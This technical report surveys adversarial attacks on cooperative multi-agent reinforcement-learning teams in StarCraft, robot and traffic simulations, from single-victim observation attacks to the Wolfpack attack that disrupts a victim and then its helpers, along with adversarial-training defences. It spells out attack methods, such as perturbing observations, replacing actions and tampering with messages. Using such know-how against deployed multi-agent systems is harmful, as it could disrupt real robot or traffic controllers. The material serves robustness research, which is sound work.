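# Attacks that hit a victim and its helpers in cooperative multi-agent systems, and defences against them

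## How cooperative agents are trained, and what an attacker can change

Two small armies fight in a computer game. On one side, a separate learned program, or agent, controls each unit, and the agents have trained together until they win nearly every battle. An attacker makes one unit take a wrong action. At the next step, a medic turns to heal it and some other team-mates move over to guard it. The attacker then disrupts those team-mates, including the medic, so the unit gets no help.

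This report covers attacks that hit a victim and then the helpers that would make up for its failure, and the training methods that protect teams from them. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) described this scenario and named the tactic the Wolfpack attack. The victim is the agent that the attacker disrupts first. A helper, which the paper calls a "follow-up agent", is a team-mate that the attacker expects to change its behaviour in response.

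The agents are trained with cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. In the cooperative multi-agent version, several agents act at once and share one reward. Researchers have proposed the method for drones, robot teams, traffic signals and energy management, but nearly all the evidence on attacks comes from simulated games.

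### The task in symbols

The standard description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It is decentralised because each agent chooses its own action, and partially observable because no agent sees the whole situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and actions.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a simulated battle |
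|---|---|---|
| $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ | the agents | the units on the trained side |
| $s$ | the state | position and health of every unit on the map |
| $o^i = O(s, i)$ | the observation that agent $i$ receives | whatever lies within unit $i$'s range of sight |
| $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ | the joint action, one action per agent | one order per unit, all carried out together |
| $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ | the probability of each next state | the rules of the game |
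| $r = R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | the reward, the same for every agent | points for damage, kills and victory |
| $\gamma$ | the discount, between 0 and 1 | usually 0.99 |

At each time step, every agent receives an observation and adds it to its history $\tau^i$ of past observations and actions. It then chooses an action based on that history, using a rule called its policy. The game moves to the next state, and the team receives a single shared reward. The agents are trained to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

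Agents learn to help each other without being told to, because they share a reward. A unit that shields a weakened team-mate deals less damage itself, but the team makes up the loss if the team-mate survives to keep shooting.

### Training together, acting apart

A designer could treat the whole team as one agent with a single controller. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that this failed even on fairly simple two-player tasks, because one agent learned something useful and the other became inactive. They give the example of a two-player football team in which the weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots mostly miss. A designer could instead train each agent separately, but each agent would then receive rewards and losses caused by team-mates' actions that it did not observe, and could not tell them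 from the results of its own actions.

Most work in this area uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history. After training, each agent acts only on its own history.

The methods that matter here are built from learned values. Agent $i$'s individual value $Q^i(\tau^i, a^i)$ scores each of its own possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The joint value $Q^{tot}(s, \mathbf{a})$ estimates the team's future reward for a combination of everybody's actions. A function called the mixer computes the joint value from the individual ones. Training then shrinks the squared gap between the joint value and a better-informed estimate, made one step later:

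$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}') - Q^{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) \right)^2$$

Training compares only the joint value with real rewards. The resulting correction passes back through the mixer to update each agent's individual values, so these values rank the agent's actions but do not by themselves predict any reward.

For this to work, the best joint action must consist of each agent's own best action. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) calls this requirement the Individual-Global-Max principle. It keeps the agents' separate choices consistent with what the team learned and makes the maximum in the formula easier to find. With ten agents and 16 actions each, finding it means comparing 160 individual values instead of about 1.1 trillion joint actions.

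### VDN, QMIX and QPLEX

The simplest mixer is the value-decomposition network, or VDN, from Sunehag and colleagues, which adds the individual values up:

$$Q^{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^i(\tau^i, a^i)$$

If each agent maximises its own term, the sum is at its maximum too. QMIX loosens the rule. Its mixer is a small neural network whose weights depend on the state and are never negative, so the joint value never falls when an individual value rises:

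$$\frac{\partial Q^{tot}}{\partial Q^i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The table gives the true reward and the joint values each method learned.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | True reward | VDN | QMIX |
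|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

When agent 1 switches from A to B, the reward rises by 1 if agent 2 plays A and by 7 if agent 2 plays B. VDN's sum has to rise by the same amount in both cases, and the learned increase was about 4.2. QMIX can fit the game exactly. Suppose each agent's value is 0 for A and 1 for B. These values add up to 0, 1 or 2, and a mixer that never decreases can turn those totals into the rewards 0, 1 and 8.

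VDN still ranks (B, B) first, so its error doesn't change the agents' choice within this game, but it can change an earlier decision that depends on the game's estimated value. Rashid and colleagues added a first step in which agent 1 chooses between this game and another that always gives a reward of 7. VDN estimated the value of the other game at 6.94 and this one at about 6.35, so it chose the other game and received 7. QMIX's estimates were 6.93 and 7.92, so it chose this game and received 8.

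QMIX has a limit of its own. Change the reward for (A, A) from 0 to 2, and agent 1 should play A if agent 2 plays A, but B if agent 2 plays B. No fixed ranking of agent 1's actions fits both cases, so no mixer that only rises can reproduce the rewards. QPLEX can. It splits each individual value into the value of the agent's best action, $V^i$, and an advantage $A^i$, which is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the rest. It then adds up the best values and weights the advantages:

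$$Q^{tot} = \sum_i V^i + \sum_i \lambda_i A^i, \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole team's actions. In the changed game, suppose each agent has a best value of 4, for B, and an advantage of −7 for A. A weight of 1 when only one agent plays A gives 8 − 7 = 1, and weights of 3/7 when both play A give 8 − 3 − 3 = 2. Every entry is then correct, and B is still each agent's best action.

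These rules are all meant to make agents agree on the best action, but an attacker usually wants the worst. With VDN and QMIX, the worst action is easy to find because, if the other agents' actions stay fixed, the action with the lowest individual value also gives the lowest joint value. This is not always true with QPLEX. In the changed game, when agent 2 plays A, agent 1's individual value is lower for A than for B, but the joint value is higher for A (2) than for B (1).

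Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training assumes agents will choose their best actions, so the joint value predicts the team's reward poorly once an agent misbehaves. An attacker that picks the action with the lowest joint value is therefore relying on the estimate where it is least accurate. That action will often be harmful, but it may not be the most harmful one available.

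### The StarCraft battles

Most of the experiments use SMAC, a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II and introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). It leaves out the game's economy and base-building and keeps only the fighting. A separate agent controls each unit on the trained side, and the game's scripted program controls the enemy.

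A unit can see to a distance of 9 and shoot to a distance of 6. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living unit in sight, friend or enemy, as well as the last action of each team-mate in sight. A team-mate out of sight looks exactly like a dead one. The unit can move north, south, east or west, attack a particular enemy within range, or stop; dead units do nothing. A Medivac heals a chosen team-mate instead of attacking. The usual reward is based on damage to enemies, kills and victory.

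*SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, notes that the units cannot send each other messages after training. A helper can therefore react to a team-mate's trouble only if it sees the trouble or its effects itself.

The usual measure is the win rate, the share of test episodes that the team wins. An episode is one battle, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The Wolfpack experiments use six maps:

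| Map | Trained team | Team size | Enemy | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | 3 | the same | 9 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 Stalkers | 3 | 3 Zealots | 9 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 5 | the same | 11 |
| 8m | 8 Marines | 8 | the same | 14 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 9 | the same | 15 |
| MMM | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 10 | the same | 16 |

These maps are easy. The two sides have equal numbers on all of them, and a team trained with plain QMIX wins more than 97% of its battles on each when it is not attacked. Only 2s3z and 1c3s5z are among the 14 maps that Samvelyan and colleagues list, which include much harder ones, such as six Zealots against 24 Zerglings. A team with equal numbers has some capacity to cover for a failing member, but an outnumbered team may not. Agents can heal teammates only on MMM. On the other five maps, they help by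 moving, drawing fire or shooting the right enemy.

### What an attacker changes

An attacker can interfere at several points in a time step. The earliest is the observation, where it can make an enemy's health appear lower than it is, for example, so that the agent's unchanged policy acts on false information. If agents exchange messages, the attacker can corrupt those instead, though standard SMAC has no messages. It can also replace the agent's chosen action before the game carries it out, as the Wolfpack attack does. Or it can take over the agent altogether. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) models this case, with team members whose actions come from an adversary's policy. Some attackers combine these methods. The one in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang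 and colleagues, 2026) changes both observations and actions.

An attacker that can replace an agent's action is more powerful than one that can only make small changes to the agent's observation. The second attacker has to find a change that makes the agent's policy choose the action the attacker wants, and for some actions no such change exists. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem and trained their attacker to prefer wrong actions that it could induce.

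All of this concerns a team that has finished learning. An attacker can also poison the training itself, for example by falsifying rewards, but that is a different problem. Poisoning also differs from adversarial training, in which the defenders attack their own team during training so that it learns to cope.

### What an attacker knows

A white-box attacker has access to the agents' learned parameters and values, while a black-box attacker does not. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) further divides black-box attackers by what they can access. An attacker with the training environment can train a substitute team and practise attacks on it. An attacker with recordings of what the agents saw and did can train an imitation of them. The paper studies two attackers with less access than these. One can read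 and alter observations, like someone intercepting network traffic, and the other can only add disturbances blindly, like someone jamming a GPS receiver with false signals.

An attack can need different access at different stages. Lin and colleagues' attacker finds harmful actions with only black-box access, by querying the agents and the game, but then uses the victim's parameters to work out the false observation. The Wolfpack attacker is among the better informed, because it uses the full state and the joint value. Agents need neither once they are deployed, and Rashid and colleagues note that the mixer can be discarded after training. Wolfpack's results are therefore better evidence of how badly a team can fail than of what an outsider could easily do.

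### How to count the budget

An attacker who could do anything at any time would defeat any team, so every experiment limits the attacker, but experiments measure the limit in different units. Attacks on observations are often limited by the size of the change. Andam and colleagues cap the change to each number in the observation at a fixed $\epsilon$. Lin and colleagues add up the changes across all 96 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and report an average total of 8.3. Lee, Kang and colleagues fix how many numbers per agent the attacker sets to zero. Their attacker also replaces actions with a certain probability, and during training Lee, Kang and colleagues raise the upper limit on that probability whenever the team wins often enough. These limits can't be converted into one another, and an attack that is small by one measure may be large by another.

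The usual budget for attacks on actions, $K$, is the maximum number of attack steps in an episode. An attack step is a time step at which the attacker changes at least one agent's action, and it counts as one step however many agents are attacked. Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave every attack in their tests the same $K$ on a given map, so the attacks had the same limit on time steps but could change different numbers of actions.

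One Wolfpack attack in their set-up lasts four steps. It targets the victim in the first step and all the chosen helpers in each of the next three. With $m$ helpers, it can change up to $1 + 3m$ actions, while an attacker that hits one agent per step can change at most four in the same time. The two limits are equal on the maps 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where $m$ is 1. The Wolfpack limit rises to seven on 2s3z, where there are two helpers, ten on 8m, and thirteen on 1c3s5z and MMM. If the Wolfpack attack does more damage than a single-victim attack on the larger maps, some of the difference may come from the number of changed actions rather than the choice of helpers.

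## 2020 to 2024: attacks on single agents, the choice of victims, and the first trained defences

Before the Wolfpack attack, most attacks disrupted one agent at a time. In 2020, Lin and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of attacks on teams trained to cooperate. Some later papers changed how the attacker picks its victim, and others trained teams to cope with attacks. These papers make quite different assumptions about what the rest of the team does while one member fails.

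### One fixed victim

Lin and colleagues attacked a QMIX team on 2s3z, one of the five-against-five maps, and always chose the same Stalker as the victim. They argued that this choice was realistic because an intruder in a distributed system may get into one machine without reaching the others.

The attack has two steps. The attacker starts by finding out which wrong actions would cost the team most. Lin and colleagues froze the policies of the other four agents, so that from the victim's position the team-mates were part of the environment, like the enemy and the map. An attacker that controls the victim then has an ordinary single-agent learning problem. It tries actions, sees the team's reward, and learns a policy $\pi^v$ that makes the total as small as possible:

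$$\min_{\pi^v} \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^v, \mathbf{a}_t^{-v})$$

Here $a^v$ is the victim's action and $\mathbf{a}^{-v}$ stands for the actions of all the others, who carry on as trained.

The attacker then stops controlling the victim directly and instead alters its observation until the victim's own policy ranks the harmful action first. Changing a single number in the observation rarely worked, because it tended to move the values of all actions in the same direction. Showing lower health, for example, may make every action look worse. The attacker therefore changes two numbers at a time, choosing the pair that best raises the value of the harmful action while lowering the rest, and repeats this until the harmful action ranks first. If that fails, it tries again with larger changes.

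Lin and colleagues also let the attacker control the victim directly to compare ways of choosing the wrong action. Each row with an attack covers 500 battles.

| How the attacker chose the victim's action | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest joint value | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest individual value | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned, to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

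With QMIX, the action with the lowest joint value should nearly always be the one with the lowest individual value, so the small gap between those two rows is probably noise. The full attack, which changed only the observation, did almost as much damage as direct control, cutting the reward from 20 to 9.4 and making the team lose every battle.

These results depend on the team as well as on the attack. A Stalker that acts at random is enough to make the team lose about 96 battles in 100, since four useful units then face five. The learned attack could therefore add few losses, though it did lower the reward further. The attack was also weaker when the attacker could change the observation only in small fixed steps. Under that limit, the team still won 81% of its battles against the version that Lin and colleagues had tuned to be easy to induce. Under a standard perturbation, which tries to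 change the victim's action without aiming at any particular one, the team won 28.7% of its battles, so this perturbation did less harm than random behaviour.

In replays, the victim walked away at the start, hid until its team was almost beaten, and then approached the enemy and died. Sometimes team-mates followed it, which is the only reaction from them that the paper describes. They had never trained with a failing member, and nobody measured whether they tried to compensate for the victim's failure. As a remedy, Lin and colleagues suggested treating every agent as a possible adversary during training, so that the others learn to respond.

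### Choosing the victim

An attacker with a fixed victim may be stuck with an agent whose failure hardly matters at that moment. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, let the attacker choose the victim again at every time step. Their attack, c-MBA, works on simulated robots in which several agents share one body. In one version of HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints, a separate agent drives each joint.

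The attacker first learns a dynamics model $f$, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. Pham and colleagues trained it on a million recorded transitions, some from the trained team and some from random behaviour. The attacker also needs a failure state $s_{fail}$, such as a robot that has stopped moving. It can take this from expert knowledge or use the recorded state that brought the lowest reward. It then looks for small changes $\Delta^i$ to the observations that bring the predicted next state as close as possible to failure:

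$$\min_{\Delta, w} \; d\big(f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),\, s_{fail}\big) \quad \text{with} \quad a_t^i = \pi^i(s_t^i + w_i \Delta^i), \quad \lVert \Delta^i \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The switch $w_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is a victim and 0 if not. Searching over switches is slow, so a second small network gives every agent a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker adjusts the weights and the false observations together, then picks the agents with the largest weights as victims.

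On the six-joint HalfCheetah, with each observed number changed by at most 0.05, attacking the victims picked by the learned choice reduced the team's reward by 33% more than attacking the best fixed victim, 80% more than attacking random victims and 35% more than attacking greedily chosen ones. The last result is odd because the greedy attacker tries every possible victim and keeps the one that brings the predicted state closest to failure. The learned choice is meant to minimise that same distance, so an exhaustive search should do at least as well. Since it did less damage, the distance to the failure state one step ahead is probably a rough guide to harm, and the learned choice may have done better for reasons that the formula does not include.

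The model need not be precise. When Pham and colleagues trained one in a single pass on a fifth of the data, the attack was about as strong as with the full version. But c-MBA looks only one step ahead, so it accounts for the team-mates' current actions but not for a correction that another joint might make to the robot's gait a moment later.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the choice of victims to the StarCraft battles. Their attack, RTCA, looks for "critical agents", the ones whose actions matter most to the team at that time step, and for the worst joint action those agents could take. It searches by differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate answers by combining them:

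1. Create 400 random candidates. Each one names the victims and gives an action for each of them.
2. For each candidate, build a new one by adding half the difference between two randomly picked candidates to a third, and mix the result with the original.
3. Estimate the team's future reward under both, with the other agents' actions unchanged, and keep whichever is worse for the team.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, take the most harmful candidate, and alter the victims' observations to induce its actions.

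The search needs a good estimate of how much a wrong action harms the team, and the joint value from ordinary training does not reliably provide one. Zhou and Liu therefore observed the trained team playing with some random actions mixed in, and trained a new joint value on the results. The update has the same form as in QMIX training, except that it uses the team's actual next joint action rather than the best one. The new value reflects how well the team usually recovers from a mistake, so RTCA takes team-mates' help into account to that extent, but it does not identify which of them help.

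The new value made the attack much stronger in some cases. With one victim on 3s5z, a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, a VDN team won 42% of its battles when the attacker used VDN's own joint value, and 6% when it used the new one. On 8m, however, the attack on a QMIX team with one victim was stronger when it used QMIX's own value.

These are the win rates of QMIX teams when the attacker could change each observed number by up to 0.1:

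| Map | No attack | One victim per step | Two victims per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 97% | 84% | 29% |
| 2s3z | 97% | 52% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 90% | 32% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 32 battles, so one battle changes it by about three percentage points. On 8m the choice of victim mattered little, and an attack that hit one randomly chosen agent per step did slightly better than RTCA, leaving the team with a win rate of 77%. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the eight identical Marines doing the same job, which often makes a random choice a good one.

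The drop in performance from one victim to two is the more interesting result for the question of helpers. On 8m, the team could tolerate one misled Marine per step but not two. However, the attacker chose the pair for the damage both would do at that moment, not because the second was about to help the first. Attacking two victims also alters twice as many observations. The table shows that the team soon fails as victims are added, but it doesn't show that helpers had been compensating for the single victim.

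An attack that changes victims isn't always worse for the team than one with a fixed victim. Lin and colleagues' attack on the same Stalker reduced the win rate on 2s3z to zero, while RTCA with one changing victim left it at 52%. However, the two attacks follow different rules on how much an observation may change, and the teams came from different training runs, so these results don't show which attack is better.

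### When team-mates pass the damage on

In the attacks described so far, the damage comes from the victims' own bad actions. Two 2023 papers studied how one corrupted agent can make healthy agents act badly too.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, proved a result for a much simpler problem than StarCraft. A bandit problem has $K$ options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, and each gives a random reward with an unknown average. ($K$ is the number of arms here, not the attack budget.) In each of $T$ rounds, $M$ agents each pull an arm. They share all the rewards they observe, so the team finds the best arm with far fewer trials than $M$ separate learners would need.

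The attacker alters the rewards that a single agent observes and wants the whole team to settle on a bad arm. Whenever the corrupted agent pulls a different arm, the attacker lowers its reading enough to keep that arm's pooled average below the bad arm's by a fixed margin. The others include the false reading in their averages and draw the same wrong conclusion. Zuo and colleagues proved that, with high probability, all agents end up pulling the bad arm in nearly every round. The cost, measured as the total change to the readings, is of order

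$$K \log T$$

The amount of tampering the attack needs does not depend on the number of agents. Cooperation is worthwhile because the team's learning rule returns to a poor-looking arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, counted across all agents, and the attacker has to tamper only with those visits. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles $\log T$.

The proof depends on every agent having the same arms. Suppose the attacker wants agent 1 to choose arm 3, but agent 2 has only arms 1 and 2. Agent 2 must keep pulling those arms and sends honest readings about them, so the attacker has to keep falsifying until the game ends, and the total amount of falsification grows in proportion to $T$. The agents are also still learning during the attack and trust each other's readings completely, whereas a fully trained SMAC team has fixed policies and sends no messages. The result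 is best taken as a clear example of how sharing can spread a fault.

An attacker can also exploit the way agents in a trained team react to one another's behaviour. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker full control of one agent but did not let it tamper with the other agents' observations or policies. The controlled agent therefore has to influence the others through ordinary behaviour, such as where it stands and when it moves. The attacker needs the full state and its own reward during training, but not the other agents' parameters. Once trained, it acts on its own agent's observations.

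To learn how to steer, the attacker trains a network that predicts each team-mate's next action from the state and everyone's current actions. It then needs a measure of influence. The usual choice is mutual information, which is how much knowing the controlled agent's action $a^{\alpha}$ reduces the uncertainty $H$ about a team-mate's next action $a^i$:

$$I(a^{\alpha}; a^i) = H(a^i \mid s, \mathbf{a}^{-\alpha}) - H(a^i \mid s, \mathbf{a}^{-\alpha}, a^{\alpha})$$

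where $\mathbf{a}^{-\alpha}$ stands for the team-mates' current actions. This has a flaw for an attacker. It can make the second term small simply by fitting in with the team, so that its own action becomes a good predictor of theirs without changing anything. Li and colleagues dropped that term and replaced the goal of general uncertainty with a specific target action for each team-mate. A second learning program picks the targets by trial and error, looking for combinations that hurt the team most in the long run. The controlled agent receives a bonus whenever its behaviour makes the targets more likely.

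The attack was tested on six SMAC tasks and six simulated-robot tasks, and the attacker always controlled the first agent. It did more damage than four competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the attacked team split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and its members then fired at scattered targets instead of killing one enemy at a time.

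Li and colleagues also ran one of the few tests outside a simulator. Ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots had learned to gather in one place. The attacker controlled one of them and earned a higher score the further apart the robots stayed. Over ten real trials per method, the new attack's average score was 5.43 higher than that of the best competing attack, a statistically significant difference. In the final positions shown in the paper, the competing attacks sent the controlled robot off alone while the other nine gathered as usual. The new attack lured one of the nine away to join the controlled robot. This is a modest effect on a group of ten, but it shows that a policy learned in simulation can mislead a physical robot that no one has tampered with.

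Lin and colleagues had noticed that their victim's team-mates sometimes followed it, and Li and colleagues made this the goal of their attack. The attack exploits team-mates' responsiveness, which the defences that other researchers were developing at the time depend on.

### Training against an attacker

To train a team against attacks, the defenders need a precise description of what the attacker may do. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, supplied one, the limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP. It is the task from the previous section with an attacker added between the agents' choices and the game. At each step the agents choose a joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The attacker sees the state, that joint action and its remaining budget $k_t$, and may substitute a different joint action $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_t$,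 which the game then carries out:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_t \sim \pi_{adv}(\cdot \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, k_t), \qquad \sum_t \mathbb{1}[\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_t \ne \mathbf{a}_t] \le K$$

The sum counts the attack steps, and $K$ is again the attack budget. Agents that are not attacked at a given step keep pursuing the team's goal, so the definition allows for them to compensate for the attacked agents.

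It also makes training manageable. Adversarial training alternates between training the attacker and training the team. While the team's policies are frozen, the attacker has an ordinary learning problem, as in Lin and colleagues' first step. The attacker is then frozen, which makes its interference a fixed part of the environment, so the team can train with QMIX or any similar method.

The choice of attackers that the team trains against matters a great deal. Four methods differ in this choice, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues later compared their own defence with all four.

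**Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL)** dates from 2017 and began as a method for a single agent. It trains a protagonist to maximise the reward and, at the same time, one adversary to minimise it. The protagonist may learn to handle little beyond that adversary's behaviour.

**RAP** (robustness via adversary populations) trains several adversaries and draws one at random during training, so the protagonist can't count on any one style of attack. However, the random draw doesn't make the adversaries differ, so they may all learn much the same attack.

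**ROMANCE**, a method by Yuan and colleagues, trains a team against attackers produced by evolutionary generation of attackers (**EGA**). EGA keeps a set of attackers that each disrupt one agent at a time. As Lee, Kang and colleagues describe it, one term in the attackers' training lowers the team's reward, and another rewards attackers for behaving differently from each other. The team trains against a selection from this set, the set evolves in response, and the cycle repeats. On several SMAC maps, Yuan and colleagues found that the resulting teams were at least as robust as those trained with other methods.

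**ERNIE**, introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), changes the agents' policies more directly by adding a training penalty that grows when a small change in an agent's observation causes a large change in its behaviour. It would make training unstable if the policy and the worst-case change each kept adjusting to the other, so the method treats the policy as the leader and the worst-case change as the follower, and each policy update accounts for how the worst-case change will respond.

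ERNIE tries to keep each agent from going wrong, and its penalty has no term for helping an agent that does. In the team versions of RARL, RAP and ROMANCE, an agent takes wrong actions during training, and the reward is higher if the other agents limit the damage.

### Single-victim attacks since 2025

Attacks on one agent at a time have continued to improve, and one is a serious test of this kind of defence. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) presents AdapAM. At every time step, AdapAM picks one victim and a harmful action to induce, using a policy whose reward rises as the team's reward falls. The policy chooses the victim first and then the action, which keeps the search small.

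AdapAM is black-box with regard to the agents, because the attacker has no access to their parameters. The attacker watches what the agents observe and do, trains imitations of them, and uses the imitations to work out false observations, which usually mislead the original agents too. However, the policy that selects victims uses the state of the environment and needs many practice episodes.

Chen and colleagues attacked plain QMIX teams and teams trained with ROMANCE. The table gives win rates before and after the attack. The last two rows come from a football simulator.

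| Setting | QMIX team | ROMANCE team |
|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% → 0% | 91% → 0% |
| 8m | 100% → 0% | 94% → 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% → 22% | 90% → 24% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% → 28% | 84% → 29% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% → 0% | 91% → 0% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |

In the four settings with fewer than ten agents, the team never won against AdapAM, and ROMANCE training hardly helped. On 8m, the QMIX team still won 32% of games under Lin and colleagues' attack on a fixed agent and 25% with Li and colleagues' controlled agent. Choosing the victim afresh therefore seems to matter a lot, though some of the gap may come from differences in how the attacks induce or choose actions. On the two large maps, a cruder attack that disturbed every agent's observations did somewhat more damage than AdapAM but was much easier to detect.

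Despite these results, team-mates may still be able to compensate for a single victim. AdapAM attacked at every step of every battle in this test, while ROMANCE trains teams against an attacker with a limited number of attack steps. AdapAM also attacks one agent per step but can switch agents as the battle develops, so it can hit several in a row. It isn't designed to target helpers, but its selection policy can learn to attack a unit that comes to the rescue if doing so lowers the team's reward.

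Attackers can also alter the messages that teammates exchange. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, May 2026) describes a white-box attack that alters some of the messages one agent receives. The attacker calculates how strongly each incoming message affects the agent's action values, and uses the result to decide which messages to change, which agent to mislead and when to act. The paper also gives the attacker new objectives. One is to make the agent take the action it rates worst, and another favours bad actions in general, weighted by how bad each one is.

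They tested 30 scenarios, combining five environments, two ways of communicating and three attack rates. Their methods improved on existing ones in half of them. The attacks had their largest effect in a traffic game with four junctions and up to 20 cars, in which the agents shared their raw observations. Average collisions per episode rose from 0.14 without an attack to 18.03 with an attack on about half of the time steps. At a 75% rate, the same attack led to 14.06 collisions, while an older rule for timing the attack led to 22.0.

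The same traffic game shows that changing an agent's action does not always cause harm. One of the older timing rules changed the misled agent's action at every attacked step, but the number of collisions rose only from 0.14 to between 0.16 and 0.17. The attacks seem to have fallen at moments when stopping or going made no difference.

Attacks had very little effect on agents that had learned their own compact messages with a method called RIAL. In the large traffic game, no attack raised the average above 0.67 collisions, and the new attacks left it close to the unattacked figure of 0.16. In some scenarios the altered messages even improved the team's results. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were less well trained than the attack assumes, since a forced change of action can help only if the original action was not the best one. The other agents had never trained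 under attack, so these tests measure how much one misled car can disrupt a team that has not practised coping with it.

### What the helpers learn, and what they don't

Lee, Hwang and colleagues observed that attacks used in training usually target only one agent, which makes it easy for the others to adapt by helping the victim. This is plausible because, at each attack step, one agent does something harmful while all the others are free to act. Over many episodes, agents that move closer, draw fire or heal bring in more reward, so their policies shift towards these actions. A team trained this way may look robust when the test attack also hits one agent at a time, because the test repeats the situation the team has practised.

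The recovery depends on the helpers being free to act. An attacker like EGA can hit different agents at different steps, but it has no rule for switching from the victim to the team-mates who are about to respond, and its budget limits how often it could do so by chance. AdapAM's results against ROMANCE teams suggest that this kind of robustness is fragile once the attacker can keep changing targets, though AdapAM has no limit on the number of steps it can attack. An attacker with a limited budget would have to predict who will help and disrupt them before the help arrives.

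## The Wolfpack attack of 2025: how it picks the victim, the helpers and the moment

Lee and colleagues based the Wolfpack attack on a prediction of this kind. Its name comes from the way wolves hunt and from the wolfpack military tactic.

The attacker picks the victim at random. It uses the joint value, which is the team's estimate of its future reward, to choose the harmful actions, the helpers and when to attack.

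### One attack, step by step

At a time step $t_{init}$, the attacker draws a victim $i$, with the same probability for every agent. It takes the joint action that the agents have just chosen, keeps everyone else's part of it, and replaces the victim's part with whichever action gives the lowest joint value:

$$\tilde{a}^i_t = \arg\min_{a^i} Q^{tot}(s_t, a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i}_t)$$

For the next $t_{WP}$ steps, the attacker leaves the victim alone and applies the same formula to each of $m$ helpers. Lee and colleagues write the set of agents under attack at step $t$ as follows, where $k_t$ is the number of attack steps left in the budget:

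$$\mathcal{N}_{t,attack} = \begin{cases} \emptyset & \text{if } k_t = 0 \\ \{i\}, \; i \text{ drawn at random} & \text{if } t = t_{init} \\ \mathcal{N}_{follow\text{-}up} \text{ (the } m \text{ helpers)} & \text{if } t_{init} < t \le t_{init} + t_{WP} \\ \emptyset & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One attack therefore takes $t_{WP} + 1$ attack steps. If the attacker may launch at most $K_{WP}$ attacks in an episode, the attack budget is

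$$K = K_{WP} \times (t_{WP} + 1)$$

In the tests, $t_{WP}$ is 3 and $K_{WP}$ is 1 or 2, so the budget is 4 or 8. The table shows one attack that Lee and colleagues illustrate on MMM, the map with a Medivac, where the budget is 8.

| Time step | Whose actions the attacker replaces | Attack steps left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | the victim's | 7 |
| 7 | the four helpers' | 6 |
| 8 | the same four helpers' | 5 |
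| 9 | the same four helpers' | 4 |
| 10 | nobody's | 4 |

The attacker never hits the victim and the helpers in the same step. From step 7 onwards, the victim can retreat or shoot as it learned to do, so any lasting damage has to come from the situation its one wrong action left it in, such as standing alone in front of the line. In an illustrated battle on 8m, with eight Marines on each side, the attack starts at step 5 and ends after step 8. The victim is still under concentrated enemy fire between steps 10 and 19, and dies.

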